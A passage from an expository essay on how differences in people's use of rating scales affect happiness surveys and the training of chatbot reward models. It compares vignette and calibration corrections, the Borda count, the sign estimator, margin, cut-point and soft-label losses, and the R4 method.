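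The endpoints may also be less obvious for chatbots than for happiness. Plant notes that a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall", because Dutch men are several inches taller on average, but he thinks the extremes of happiness are similar in every society. The best answer a rater can imagine from a chatbot, however, probably depends on which chatbots she has used.

To test whether people share a scale, researchers often use vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Respondents rate how satisfied each invented person is with life. If everyone imagines the same level of satisfaction, differences between their ratings show differences in scale use, which researchers can then remove from people's ratings of their own lives. Plant reviews two such corrections:

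| Comparison | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction of women and men worldwide | 2.95 and 2.93 | 2.91 and 2.93 |
| Denmark's rank among the European countries studied | 1st | 3rd |

The first correction reverses the order only because the original gap was tiny. Plant estimates that countries in the European study moved by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which is too little to put a very satisfied country among the unsatisfied ones.

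He also doubts that vignettes measure only how people use the scale. One vignette describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, little spare money and grandchildren who visit regularly. About 30 per cent of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied, and 20 per cent dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These raters may disagree about how good John's life is. If so, a correction based on their ratings of John would remove a real difference of opinion.

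### What each correction assumes

Developers and researchers can correct for differences in how people use the scale by rescaling each person's ratings, without asking any new questions. Each rescaling method treats some quantity as equal for everyone, and is right only if that quantity represents the same amount of liking for each person. A z-score, for example, is a rating minus the rater's mean, divided by the standard deviation of their ratings.

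| Method | Assumption about people | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Add the raw ratings | One step means the same to everyone | X |
| Subtract each rater's mean | People differ in leniency, but one step still means the same to everyone | X |
| Divide by each rater's range | The gap between best and worst answers is equally large for everyone | Y |
| Use z-scores | Liking varies by the same amount for everyone | X or Y |
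| Count just-noticeable differences | Barely noticeable improvements matter equally to everyone | Unknown without repeated choices |

The result with z-scores depends on the raters' other grades. Suppose rater 2 gives 3 and 4 equally often, so his standard deviation is 0.5 and he prefers Y by 2 standard deviations. If rater 1 gives all five grades equally often, her standard deviation is 1.41, so she prefers X by 1.41 standard deviations and Y wins. But if she gives eight answers in ten a 3, one a 1 and one a 5, her standard deviation is 0.89, so she prefers X by 2.24 standard deviations and X wins.

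Dividing by the range has a similar weakness. Suppose rater 2 reads another, terrible answer and gives it a 1. His range grows from 1 to 3, his preference for Y shrinks from 1 to 0.33, and X wins, although neither rater has changed any judgement of X or Y. Both methods also require the raters to have seen comparable sets of answers. If rater 2 saw only mediocre answers, his range is narrow because of how the developer assigned the work.

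### Calibration questions

Rescaling treats every difference in spread as a difference in scale use, even real differences in how much people's feelings vary. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to separate the two with calibration questions, for which the true answer should be the same for everyone. Some of these questions are vignettes, and others ask about things on the screen, such as how dark a circle is.

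They surveyed 3,358 people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants answered 33 questions about their wellbeing and 18 calibration questions, all on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). Apart from random error, each person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a linear function of everyone else's, so two numbers can describe how a person uses the scale: a shifter for where their ratings are centred and a stretcher for how widely they spread.

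For example, suppose the average person rates the darkness of three circles 20, 50 and 80, and one respondent rates them 40, 55 and 70. Each of her answers equals 30 plus half the average answer. If she uses the scale the same way for satisfaction with life, her 65 corresponds to an average person's 70, since 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65. The same method could help explain rater 2's narrow range, which would look like a habit if he also rated pale and dark circles only 3 or 4, but like an opinion about the answers if he used the whole scale for circles.

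Benjamin and colleagues found large differences in how people use rating scales. People who gave higher numbers to the calibration questions also tended to give higher numbers for their wellbeing, and people who spread their answers more widely on one set tended to do so on the other. About three fifths of the variance in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another. When people answered again a median of seven weeks later, about half the variance in the shifter (how high a person's ratings are overall) and nearly 90 per cent of the variance in the stretcher (how widely they are spread) had persisted. Subtracting each person's average rating removes only differences in the shifter, which is the less stable of the two.

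The correction barely changed how life satisfaction related to age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. One reason for the difference is that people's use of the scale varies more in some parts of it than in others. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to calibration questions with an average answer near 70, but their answers differed when the average was near 55. Correcting for both scale use and random error also cut the measured inequality in wellbeing, expressed as a variance, by more than half.

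Whether these differences cancel out in a large group depends on who has them, and the evidence is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues found that both centring and spread varied between demographic groups, although they varied more within groups. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no systematic demographic pattern in spacing, even when they examined each part of the scale separately, though they suggest that numeracy or cultural background might still matter. The results are compatible, because two people can both space their ratings evenly while one uses twice as much of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) reports that some people use only a few focal values of the scale. Education predicts who does this, and he argues that this helps explain why education has seemed to have little effect on life satisfaction once researchers account for income.

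With only a few calibration questions per person, estimates of an individual's corrected wellbeing are biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and correlations for groups instead. A reward model is trained on individual judgements, so each annotator would need a separate correction. This may be more practical for annotators than for survey respondents, since someone who grades hundreds of answers has time for plenty of calibration questions.

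Two economists reviewed the study for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an interim evaluation published while a revision was under way. Alberto Prati worried that even two extra questions are a burden in a large survey. Caspar Kaiser, of Kaiser and Lepinteur, saw a trade-off in choosing the questions. People are more likely to see a circle the same way as each other, but they are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own wellbeing when they rate a vignette. He also wanted the method compared with existing corrections and tested outside an American online sample. He thought the most important finding was that the correction changed the estimated influences on life satisfaction very little.

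### Pooled choices and the Borda count

When raters choose between two answers, they have no scale to stretch and each choice counts once, but a reward model fitted to many people's choices still has to give each answer one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

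Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C, and always choose the one they like more. Suppose also that we somehow know their utilities on a common scale:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of three raters | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the other two | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others in 60 per cent of choices. B beats C every time, which gives B the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's and C a score 1.24 lower than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, although they actually choose A 60 per cent of the time.

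The Borda count is, in effect, another way to normalise each rater's utilities. It replaces a rater's utility for an answer with the share of the other answers she likes less than that one. For the first three raters, A is 8 units better than B and B is 2 units better than C, but each gap counts as one place in the ranking. As with dividing by the range, the result depends on which other answers are in the data, and A would come first if C were left out.

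Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their choices gives the chatbot a lower score for mentioning the grant. Poorer students then lose information they rely on so that the majority can avoid a slight annoyance. But giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always a fault. They add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

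They also prove that no algorithm can recover average utility from such choices in general. If we multiply the last two raters' utilities by 10, B's average rises to 13.2 while A's stays at 6, yet every choice stays the same. We can still recover the ranking by average utility in the special case where people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. This condition fails when people disagree more about some subjects than others.

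Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with nothing in the data to show which raters had done which. The test included jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that scored answers by the low end of their range did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the standard model. Developers can see from a wide range that raters disagree, but not whose preference is stronger.

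### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard training discounts the people who are surest of their choices. Suppose 70 per cent of users like a new answer 1 unit more than the old one, and 30 per cent like it 10 units less. On average, the new answer is 2.3 units worse. If each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks the new answer 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. Overall, the new answer wins 51 per cent of choices, so the reward model scores it higher. The result would be the same if the second group liked it 1,000 units less.

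For data with normally distributed features, they show that standard training produces a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first answer in a pair. A user who is torn between two answers (p = 0.5) gets a weight of 0.25 on that pair, while one who is 99 per cent sure gets about 0.01.

The sign estimator assumes that users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If so, the answer most people would choose also has the higher average utility, and the size of the majority doesn't matter. Aouad and colleagues therefore train the reward model to rank the more popular answer first in as many pairs as possible, rather than to match the share of people who choose each answer. In the example with five raters, this would rank A first, as average utility does.

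The sign estimator depends heavily on the assumption that utilities are symmetric, which fails when a minority has very strong preferences. In the example with the 70 and 30 per cent groups, utilities are not symmetric, and the sign estimator would also prefer the new answer because it wins 51 per cent of choices. It would make the same mistake with the Pell Grant.

The average that Aouad and colleagues want to recover also has a built-in unit. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the unit is the amount of noise in the judgements, but here each user's utilities are measured against that user's own noise. Averaging them is therefore equivalent to counting just-noticeable differences, and it gives a careful rater more weight than a careless one with identical feelings. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem in support of average utility, but the theorem doesn't favour this unit over any other.

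They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another in 43,834 pairs. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The direction of the learned reward was 63 degrees away from the true average with standard training and 41 degrees away with the sign estimator, where 0 would be perfect and 90 unrelated. With the sign estimator, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the true average fell from 12 or 13 per cent (the paper gives both figures) to about 8 per cent. Sorting users into two groups and fitting a model to each also beat standard training, but by less. The experiment does not show that the gain carries over to real people, whose disagreements may be larger or more lopsided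 than a language model estimates.

### Learning from raters' habits

Graded answers contain information about raters that a plain average discards. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 39 people in Thailand to the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives of different generations at holiday gatherings. Each answer was on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5. The paper uses the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers.

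They compared two methods. One took the distribution of the first group's answers and pulled it towards the usual distribution across all questions. The other trained a small neural network to predict the second group's answers from the first group's. The researchers also merged the 11 categories into five and into two to see whether finer answers helped:

| Categories | People the network needed to match the simpler method |
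|---|---|
| 2 | About 17 where the simpler method used 18 |
| 5 | 44% fewer |
| 11 | 54% fewer |

The network had little to learn from when there were only two categories, but with more it could use the fact that each person had answered many questions. For example, to estimate how many people would answer above 2, the simpler method only counts those who did, so it treats a 1 and a −5 alike. But if a rater who is usually harsh gives a 1, the others probably gave higher ratings, and the network can learn this from earlier questions.

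Kagrecha and colleagues argue that developers could save money in the same way, since they often collect graded comparisons and then reduce them to wins and losses. When the researchers measured error in ways closer to those used in reward-model training, the network needed 29 per cent fewer people with five categories and 36 per cent fewer with 11. But training the network requires extra ratings. In their example, 20 people rate each of 10,000 items, which takes 200,000 ratings. With the network, 14 people would rate each item and another 20 would rate 1,000 of them for training, which would take 160,000 ratings, or 20 per cent fewer.

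These figures come from one small group in which everyone answered every question, and Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model on the results. Large annotation projects divide the work among many people, so each person answers only a small share of the questions. The network also learns to predict the ratings other people would give, so it learns their habits in using the scale. If most of those people gave only 3s and 4s, it would learn to predict 3s and 4s, no matter how much they liked what they were rating.

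## How reward models are trained on graded judgements

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce the value of a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model's output fits people's grades. What the model learns from the grades depends on the loss function. One loss function may treat the step from a grade of 3 to a grade of 4 as exactly one unit, while another uses only the fact that 4 is higher than 3.

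In the formulas below, r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and s = r(A) − r(B) is the gap between the scores of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

### Squared error on the ratings

The most literal method trains the reward model to predict the rating itself. Nvidia built its HelpSteer2 dataset for this purpose. It contains about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and three to five annotators rated every answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, remove outlying ratings, average the rest to get y, and minimize

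(r − y)².

Squared error penalizes a miss of one grade equally anywhere on the scale, so predicting 1 for an answer rated 0 adds as much loss as predicting 4 for an answer rated 3. It also trains the reward model to predict averages. If half the answers of some kind earn a 0 and half earn a 4, the best prediction for that kind is 2, the same as for answers that always earn a 2. A rater who finds the step from 0 to 1 much larger than the other steps would prefer the answers that always earn a 2.

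A reward model trained on all five attributes outputs five numbers, which developers combine into a weighted sum:

w₁·helpfulness + w₂·correctness + w₃·coherence + w₄·complexity + w₅·verbosity.

Each pair of weights fixes how many steps of coherence make up for one step of correctness, and that number is the same everywhere on both scales. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and coherence 0.4. An answer with 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence gets 3.2, and one with 3 and 4 gets 3.4, so the second ranks higher. If the step from nearly correct (3) to fully correct (4) is worth two ordinary steps, the first answer should get 3.8 and rank higher. No choice of weights can express this, because a weight applies equally to every step of an attribute. Adding the scores also treats coherence as worth as much in a wrong answer as in a right one.

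Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the highest score on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks. They tried values between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, which allows about four million combinations. Each task has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. Inferring trade-offs from which answers win is similar to conjoint measurement, except that conjoint measurement would let every step of every attribute have its own size.

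The weighted sum scored 92.4 on RewardBench, even though its weights had been tuned on that benchmark. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0, so adding the other four ratings brought no visible benefit.

Taking the ratings literally is useful in practice because the predictions mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the labels. A 3 still means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every answer below some threshold. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.50 to 2.65, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

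### Keeping only the winner

A developer who distrusts the numbers can discard them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta handled graded preferences for its Llama 3 models. Annotators graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta merged the first two grades and dropped every comparison that received either of the other two.

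If A is the winner, the loss is

−ln σ(s),

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It treats all wins as equal and makes no assumption about how far apart the grades are. The sizes of the gaps then have to come from how often similar answers win, with all the difficulties of the missing comma.

HelpSteer2 gives an idea of how much information this wastes. After rating two answers, the annotators also compared them, using six grades from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The combined comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. In 93.4 per cent of the strong preferences, the helpfulness ratings were 3 or 4 points apart, whereas in slight preferences they were most often one point apart. Ratings and comparisons agreed much better here than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, partly because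 the same people did both tasks in one sitting. The comparisons also added information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Developers who keep only the winner of each pair may still have done arithmetic on the grades first. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which those three grades were far apart, and then the pairs whose rounded average was 0, which made up 22 per cent of the rest. The Bradley-Terry model uses disagreement to estimate how close two answers are, so filtering it out can change the estimated gaps. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, and each prefers answers with some feature 75 per cent of the time. The odds for a single annotator are 3 to 1, a gap of 1.10. If the developer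 keeps only unanimous pairs, the odds become 27 to 1 and the gap 3.30. In this simple case every gap triples, so only the unit changes. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes on some kinds of prompt, the gaps there will grow by a different factor.

### Margins and weights set by hand

Developers can keep the grades by writing numbers for them into the loss. For Llama 2, Meta experimented with subtracting a margin m from the gap:

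−ln σ(s − m),

where m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This puts neighbouring grades exactly one unit of log-odds apart.

The margins carry over almost directly into the rewards. Suppose three in four annotators prefer A and the rest prefer B. Without a margin, the reward gap that minimises the loss is 1.10. If all the annotators call their favourite "slightly better", the gap rises to 1.78, and if they all call it "significantly better", it rises to 3.70. Most of the 3.70 comes from the developer's choice of 3 as the margin for "significantly better".

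A margin also discourages only gaps that are too small. If annotators call A "slightly better" and the reward model scores it 6 units higher than B, the loss is just 0.007. Training therefore doesn't keep the gaps for slight preferences small.

Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm. Their scaled loss is

−m·ln σ(s),

with m equal to 3, 2 or 1. One "much better" then counts as much as three comparisons marked "slightly better". If one annotator calls A much better and three call B slightly better, the two sides balance and the best gap is 0. When everyone uses the same grade, the weight makes no difference to the best gap for that pair, although it still affects how strongly the pair counts against others during training.

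The annotators' guidelines defined the grades by kinds of fault, and the annotators never said that "much better" was worth three times "slightly better". They were to choose "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or format, when the answers followed instructions and were correct to the same degree. "Much better" was for cases where, for example, one answer was correct and the other incorrect, or only one answer followed all the instructions. In one of the guidelines' examples, the answer must be a list whose items begin with lower-case letters. The losing answer uses capitals and also gets facts about respiration wrong, and both faults count against it. With a single margin for "much better", a false medical claim and a badly labelled list are treated as equally serious.

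In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose these numbers by intuition and must retune them whenever the grades change. Neither loss is derived from a model of how people assign grades, so the data cannot show that the numbers are wrong.

### Learned cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers from the data by applying the cut-point model to gaps between answers. Suppose an annotator perceives the gap as s + e, where e is a random error that follows the logistic curve. She chooses a particular grade when the perceived gap lies between the cut-points a and b. The probability that it lies below b is σ(b − s), and the probability that it lies below a is σ(a − s). The likelihood of one graded comparison is therefore

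P(grade) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s),

and the loss is −ln P(grade). For the highest grade, b is infinite and the first term is 1. For the lowest grade, a is minus infinity and the second term is 0. With only two grades and a single cut-point at 0, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

HelpSteer2 has seven grades once the averaged comparisons include ties, so there are six cut-points. Suppose they lie at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward model puts A ahead by 2:

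| Grade | Range of perceived gaps | Probability when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 27% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |
| B better, to any degree | below −0.5 | 8% |

If the annotator says "better", the loss is −ln 0.35, or about 1.0. Training adjusts the reward model and the cut-points together to make the observed grades as probable as possible. If "slightly better" covers a wide range of gaps and "better" a narrow one, the cut-points can move to reflect that.

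This loss also penalises gaps that are too large. With these cut-points, a pair graded "slightly better" with a gap of 6 has a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.007 under Meta's margin. The reward model can therefore learn that a missing comma is a small fault even if everyone notices it, which it could not learn from choices alone. But s has to represent both how large annotators think the difference is and how sure they are about it. At a gap of 1, in the middle of "slightly better", the model predicts that annotators will prefer the worse answer 18 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent of them do, no single gap fits both that rate and the grade "slightly better" with these cut-points.

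Instead of assuming how grades are spaced, the method assumes that all annotators use the same cut-points for every kind of prompt and that their errors are equally large for every pair. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the reward model puts every training pair in its correct range, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so training would increase them without limit. To prevent this, they add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared cut-points, which makes the unit of the reward depend partly on the developer's choice of λ.

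They tested three ways of learning cut-points on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The symmetric version assumes that preferring A by some grade is the mirror image of preferring B by that grade, and the asymmetric version lets the two sides differ. The third, called the all-threshold loss, drops the probability model and instead adds up penalties for being on the wrong side of each cut-point. Training three small language models on each dataset gives six scores per method. Their averages are:

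| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-points, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Weights set by hand | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margins set by hand | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Cut-points, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric version has the best average, and it came first in 7 of the 12 combinations of test, dataset and language model. A hand-set method came first in 4. However, Afsharrad and colleagues used one random seed, and their results suggest that scores vary a good deal by chance. When they corrupted the training grades, 75 per cent corruption gave a RewardBench score of 80.8 and 100 per cent gave 84.6. More corruption should not help, so some of this 3.8-point difference is probably noise. The symmetric version's average lead over hand-set weights is less than 2 points.

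The paper also reports that its method reduces the severity of errors by 87 per cent. When a plain Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong answer higher on RewardBench, the gap averaged 3.83 units, against 0.50 for the symmetric version. But the two models' rewards are in different units, and the penalty on the cut-points keeps the symmetric version's rewards small. Dividing all of a model's rewards by 8 would reduce the severity of its errors by 87.5 per cent without correcting any of them. A fair comparison would divide the size of each error by the typical gap in the same model's correct predictions.

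#### Predicting how much better

A more relevant test is whether the reward model can predict the grade on new pairs. On 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade for 29.7 per cent and came within one grade for 72.5 per cent. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained reward models with margins, weights and soft labels, then froze them and fitted cut-points. The best of these came within one grade for 48.7 per cent.

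Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that developers need to learn the cut-points and the rewards together. But the three alternative methods did surprisingly badly. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that about 55 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were rated as a tie or a slight preference. If the 448 test pairs are typical, always predicting a tie would come within one grade more often than any of the three. Overfitting is one likely reason. Afsharrad and colleagues went through the training data five times, whereas Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after a single pass. Overfitting would make the reward gaps unusually wide on the training pairs, so cut-points fitted to those gaps would be wrong for new pairs. The 72.5 per cent is still a real improvement on always predicting a tie, so the reward model did learn something about the size of preferences.

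### Soft labels

Another way to keep the grades is to turn each one into a probability. If Z is the probability attached to a grade, the loss is

−Z·ln σ(s) − (1 − Z)·ln σ(−s).

The loss is smallest when σ(s) equals Z. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of Z for four grades, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The developer again chooses the spacing, but this loss penalises gaps that are too large as well as those that are too small. The next table compares all these losses for a pair that annotators grade "slightly better", with Z = 0.75, a margin and weight of 1, and the cut-points from the earlier example.

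| Method | Loss at a gap of 1 | Loss at a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Soft label | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| Learned cut-points | 1.41 | 4.97 |

Only differences within a row matter. The first three methods favour the larger gap and the last two favour the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues justify soft labels under a condition they call marginal unbiasedness. For every pair of answers, the average of the label Z across annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A, and annotators can choose A (Z = 1), a tie (0.5) or B (0). The condition holds if 60 per cent choose A and 40 per cent choose a tie, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If annotators can only choose A or B, so that Z is always 0 or 1, the condition holds when they represent the population.

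Liu and colleagues present this assumption as no stricter than the usual one about choices, but with more than two grades it restricts the numbers considerably. Because it concerns an average of Z, the steps between labels must be equal in terms of population share. If the labels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 satisfy it, changing 0.75 to 0.8 will generally break it, even though the order stays the same. The labels must also express how many people agree, whereas annotators may be reporting how large the difference is. In the comma example, 99 per cent of readers prefer the correct copy, but if they all call it "slightly better", Z averages about 0.75.

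To fix this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the label a definite number but changes the question. An annotator who follows the instruction would give the comma the top grade, because nearly everyone would prefer the correct copy. The grades would then give the same information as a large number of plain choices and no longer indicate how much a difference matters. HelpSteer2's guidelines, by contrast, reserve "slightly better" for minor differences.

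Liu and colleagues support the condition with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But the competitors guessed in pounds, a unit that has equal steps and means the same to everyone. Liu and colleagues also prove that for any set of labels covering the true share, some pattern of answers satisfies the condition. This proof doesn't show that annotators actually answer that way.

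If the condition does hold, finer grades make training less noisy, because a label of 0.75 is closer to a true share of 0.8 than a label of 0 or 1 is. In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that finer grades produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and that including some ties also helped. One of the four types of label in these experiments was the exact share, which individual human annotators cannot supply. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, the grades came from real annotators and the developers had to pick the probabilities, and soft labels came last in the averages. The contrast suggests that soft labels depend on having the right probabilities, though the two papers differ in too many ways to be sure.

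### Ratings as an order

Reward models can also learn from ratings without using any spacing between the rating levels. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method called R4, developed for simulated robots. A person watches short clips of a robot's behaviour and rates each one, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The reward model scores every moment in a clip, and the clip's return is the sum of those scores, with later moments given less weight.

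At each step of training, R4 draws one clip from each rating category and ranks the clips by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. (R4 uses a smooth approximation to the ranks, since actual ranks jump suddenly and give the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust.)

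This loss is also a squared error, but its numbers represent only places in an order. The method draws one clip from each category, so the correct ranks are always 0, 1, 2 and so on, however far apart the rater considers the categories to be. The loss is zero whenever the order is right, whatever the size of the gaps, and it does not limit how much clips in the same category may differ. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, instead divides the possible returns into fixed ranges and pulls each clip's return towards the middle of its range.

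Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the smallest R4 loss are exactly those that put the categories in the right order. Under their assumptions, the person's true reward function is always among them, whereas the earlier method can exclude it. R4 therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions that order the categories correctly but space them differently. The order still gives some indirect information about the size of the reward at each moment, because it restricts which sums of rewards can be larger than others, as in conjoint measurement.

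The proof assumes that ratings contain no errors, so every clip rated "good" must truly be better than every clip rated "neutral". People who rate the same chatbot answer differently on different days would violate this assumption. To test the method with real people, Kharyal and colleagues asked eight participants to rate clips from one or both of two robot tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. Participants chose how many categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a category. They also often gave different ratings to clips that the task's built-in reward function scored alike, which could reflect mistakes or preferences that the function doesn't capture.

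The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they did not have to put different people's categories on the same scale. On both tasks, robots trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with the earlier rating method (p < 0.006). Participants found the rating easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the sample was small, with eight people, and the researchers did not compare R4 with ordinary regression or with pairwise choices. They also judged success by the built-in reward function, so they did not measure whether the robots did what each participant wanted.

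In simulations with error-free ratings, R4 achieved higher final performance on four of six tasks than four other methods, three of them based on choices. This suggests that a reward model can learn much from the order of ratings alone when the ratings are reliable. Nobody has shown that the same is true for a large chatbot dataset, in which many people each rate a few answers and often disagree.

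### Whether fewer assumptions have helped

HelpSteer2 made a matched comparison possible, because it has both ratings and graded comparisons for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the ones Afsharrad and colleagues used, and reported these RewardBench scores in 2024:

| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness regression |
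|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression, which assumes the most about the numbers, scored slightly higher than every Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. It beat the weighted version by only 0.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less reliable. They concluded that the data's format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it.

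Combining both kinds of judgement gave the best result. The regression model scored 93.7 after further training on weighted comparisons. Extrapolating the change between the two models raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The combination may do better because comparisons can separate answers with equal ratings, and did so for nearly half of such pairs.

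Later work has partly confirmed these results. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, weights again beat margins on RewardBench but lost to them on RM-Bench. Symmetric learned cut-points did better than both on average. Asymmetric cut-points, which rest on fewer assumptions, did worse, as did the all-threshold loss, which has no probability model. The tests left out regression on ratings, which treats the steps between ratings as equal, so they do not show whether learned cut-points would beat it.

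So far, methods that use the grades have usually done better than those that discard them, even when the numbers assigned to the grades were guesses, so reward models have not improved steadily as developers dropped assumptions. The choice of loss seems to matter less than the underlying language model. The plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5 with a 70-billion-parameter model, while the best loss with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.3.

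As with RewardBench 2, however, these scores provide very little information about spacing, because they depend only on which answer wins. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, moved every training grade up or down by one level at random, which could turn "better" into "slightly better" or "much better" but could never change the winner into the loser. The RewardBench score was 84.6 with these grades and 84.3 with the original ones. When they instead replaced half the grades with completely random ones, which often did change the winner, the score fell to 75.7.

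Predicting grades on new pairs tests the spacing of rewards better than predicting winners does. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and annotators call each one "slightly better" than the one below it and "better" than the one two places below. A cut-point at a gap of 1.5 separates the two grades. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1, 4 and 9. The gap between the top two answers is now 5 and should count as "slightly better", while the gap between the lowest answer and the one two places above it is 4 and should count as "better". No cut-point can give the larger gap the lower grade, so the squared rewards would fail the test even though they rank every pair correctly.

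## Adding rewards across prompts and over time

Squaring rewards does no harm if a developer only wants the best of several answers to one prompt. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores doesn't change which answer that is, and neither does applying any other increasing function. The developer could use a different function for each prompt, because only scores for the same prompt are compared.

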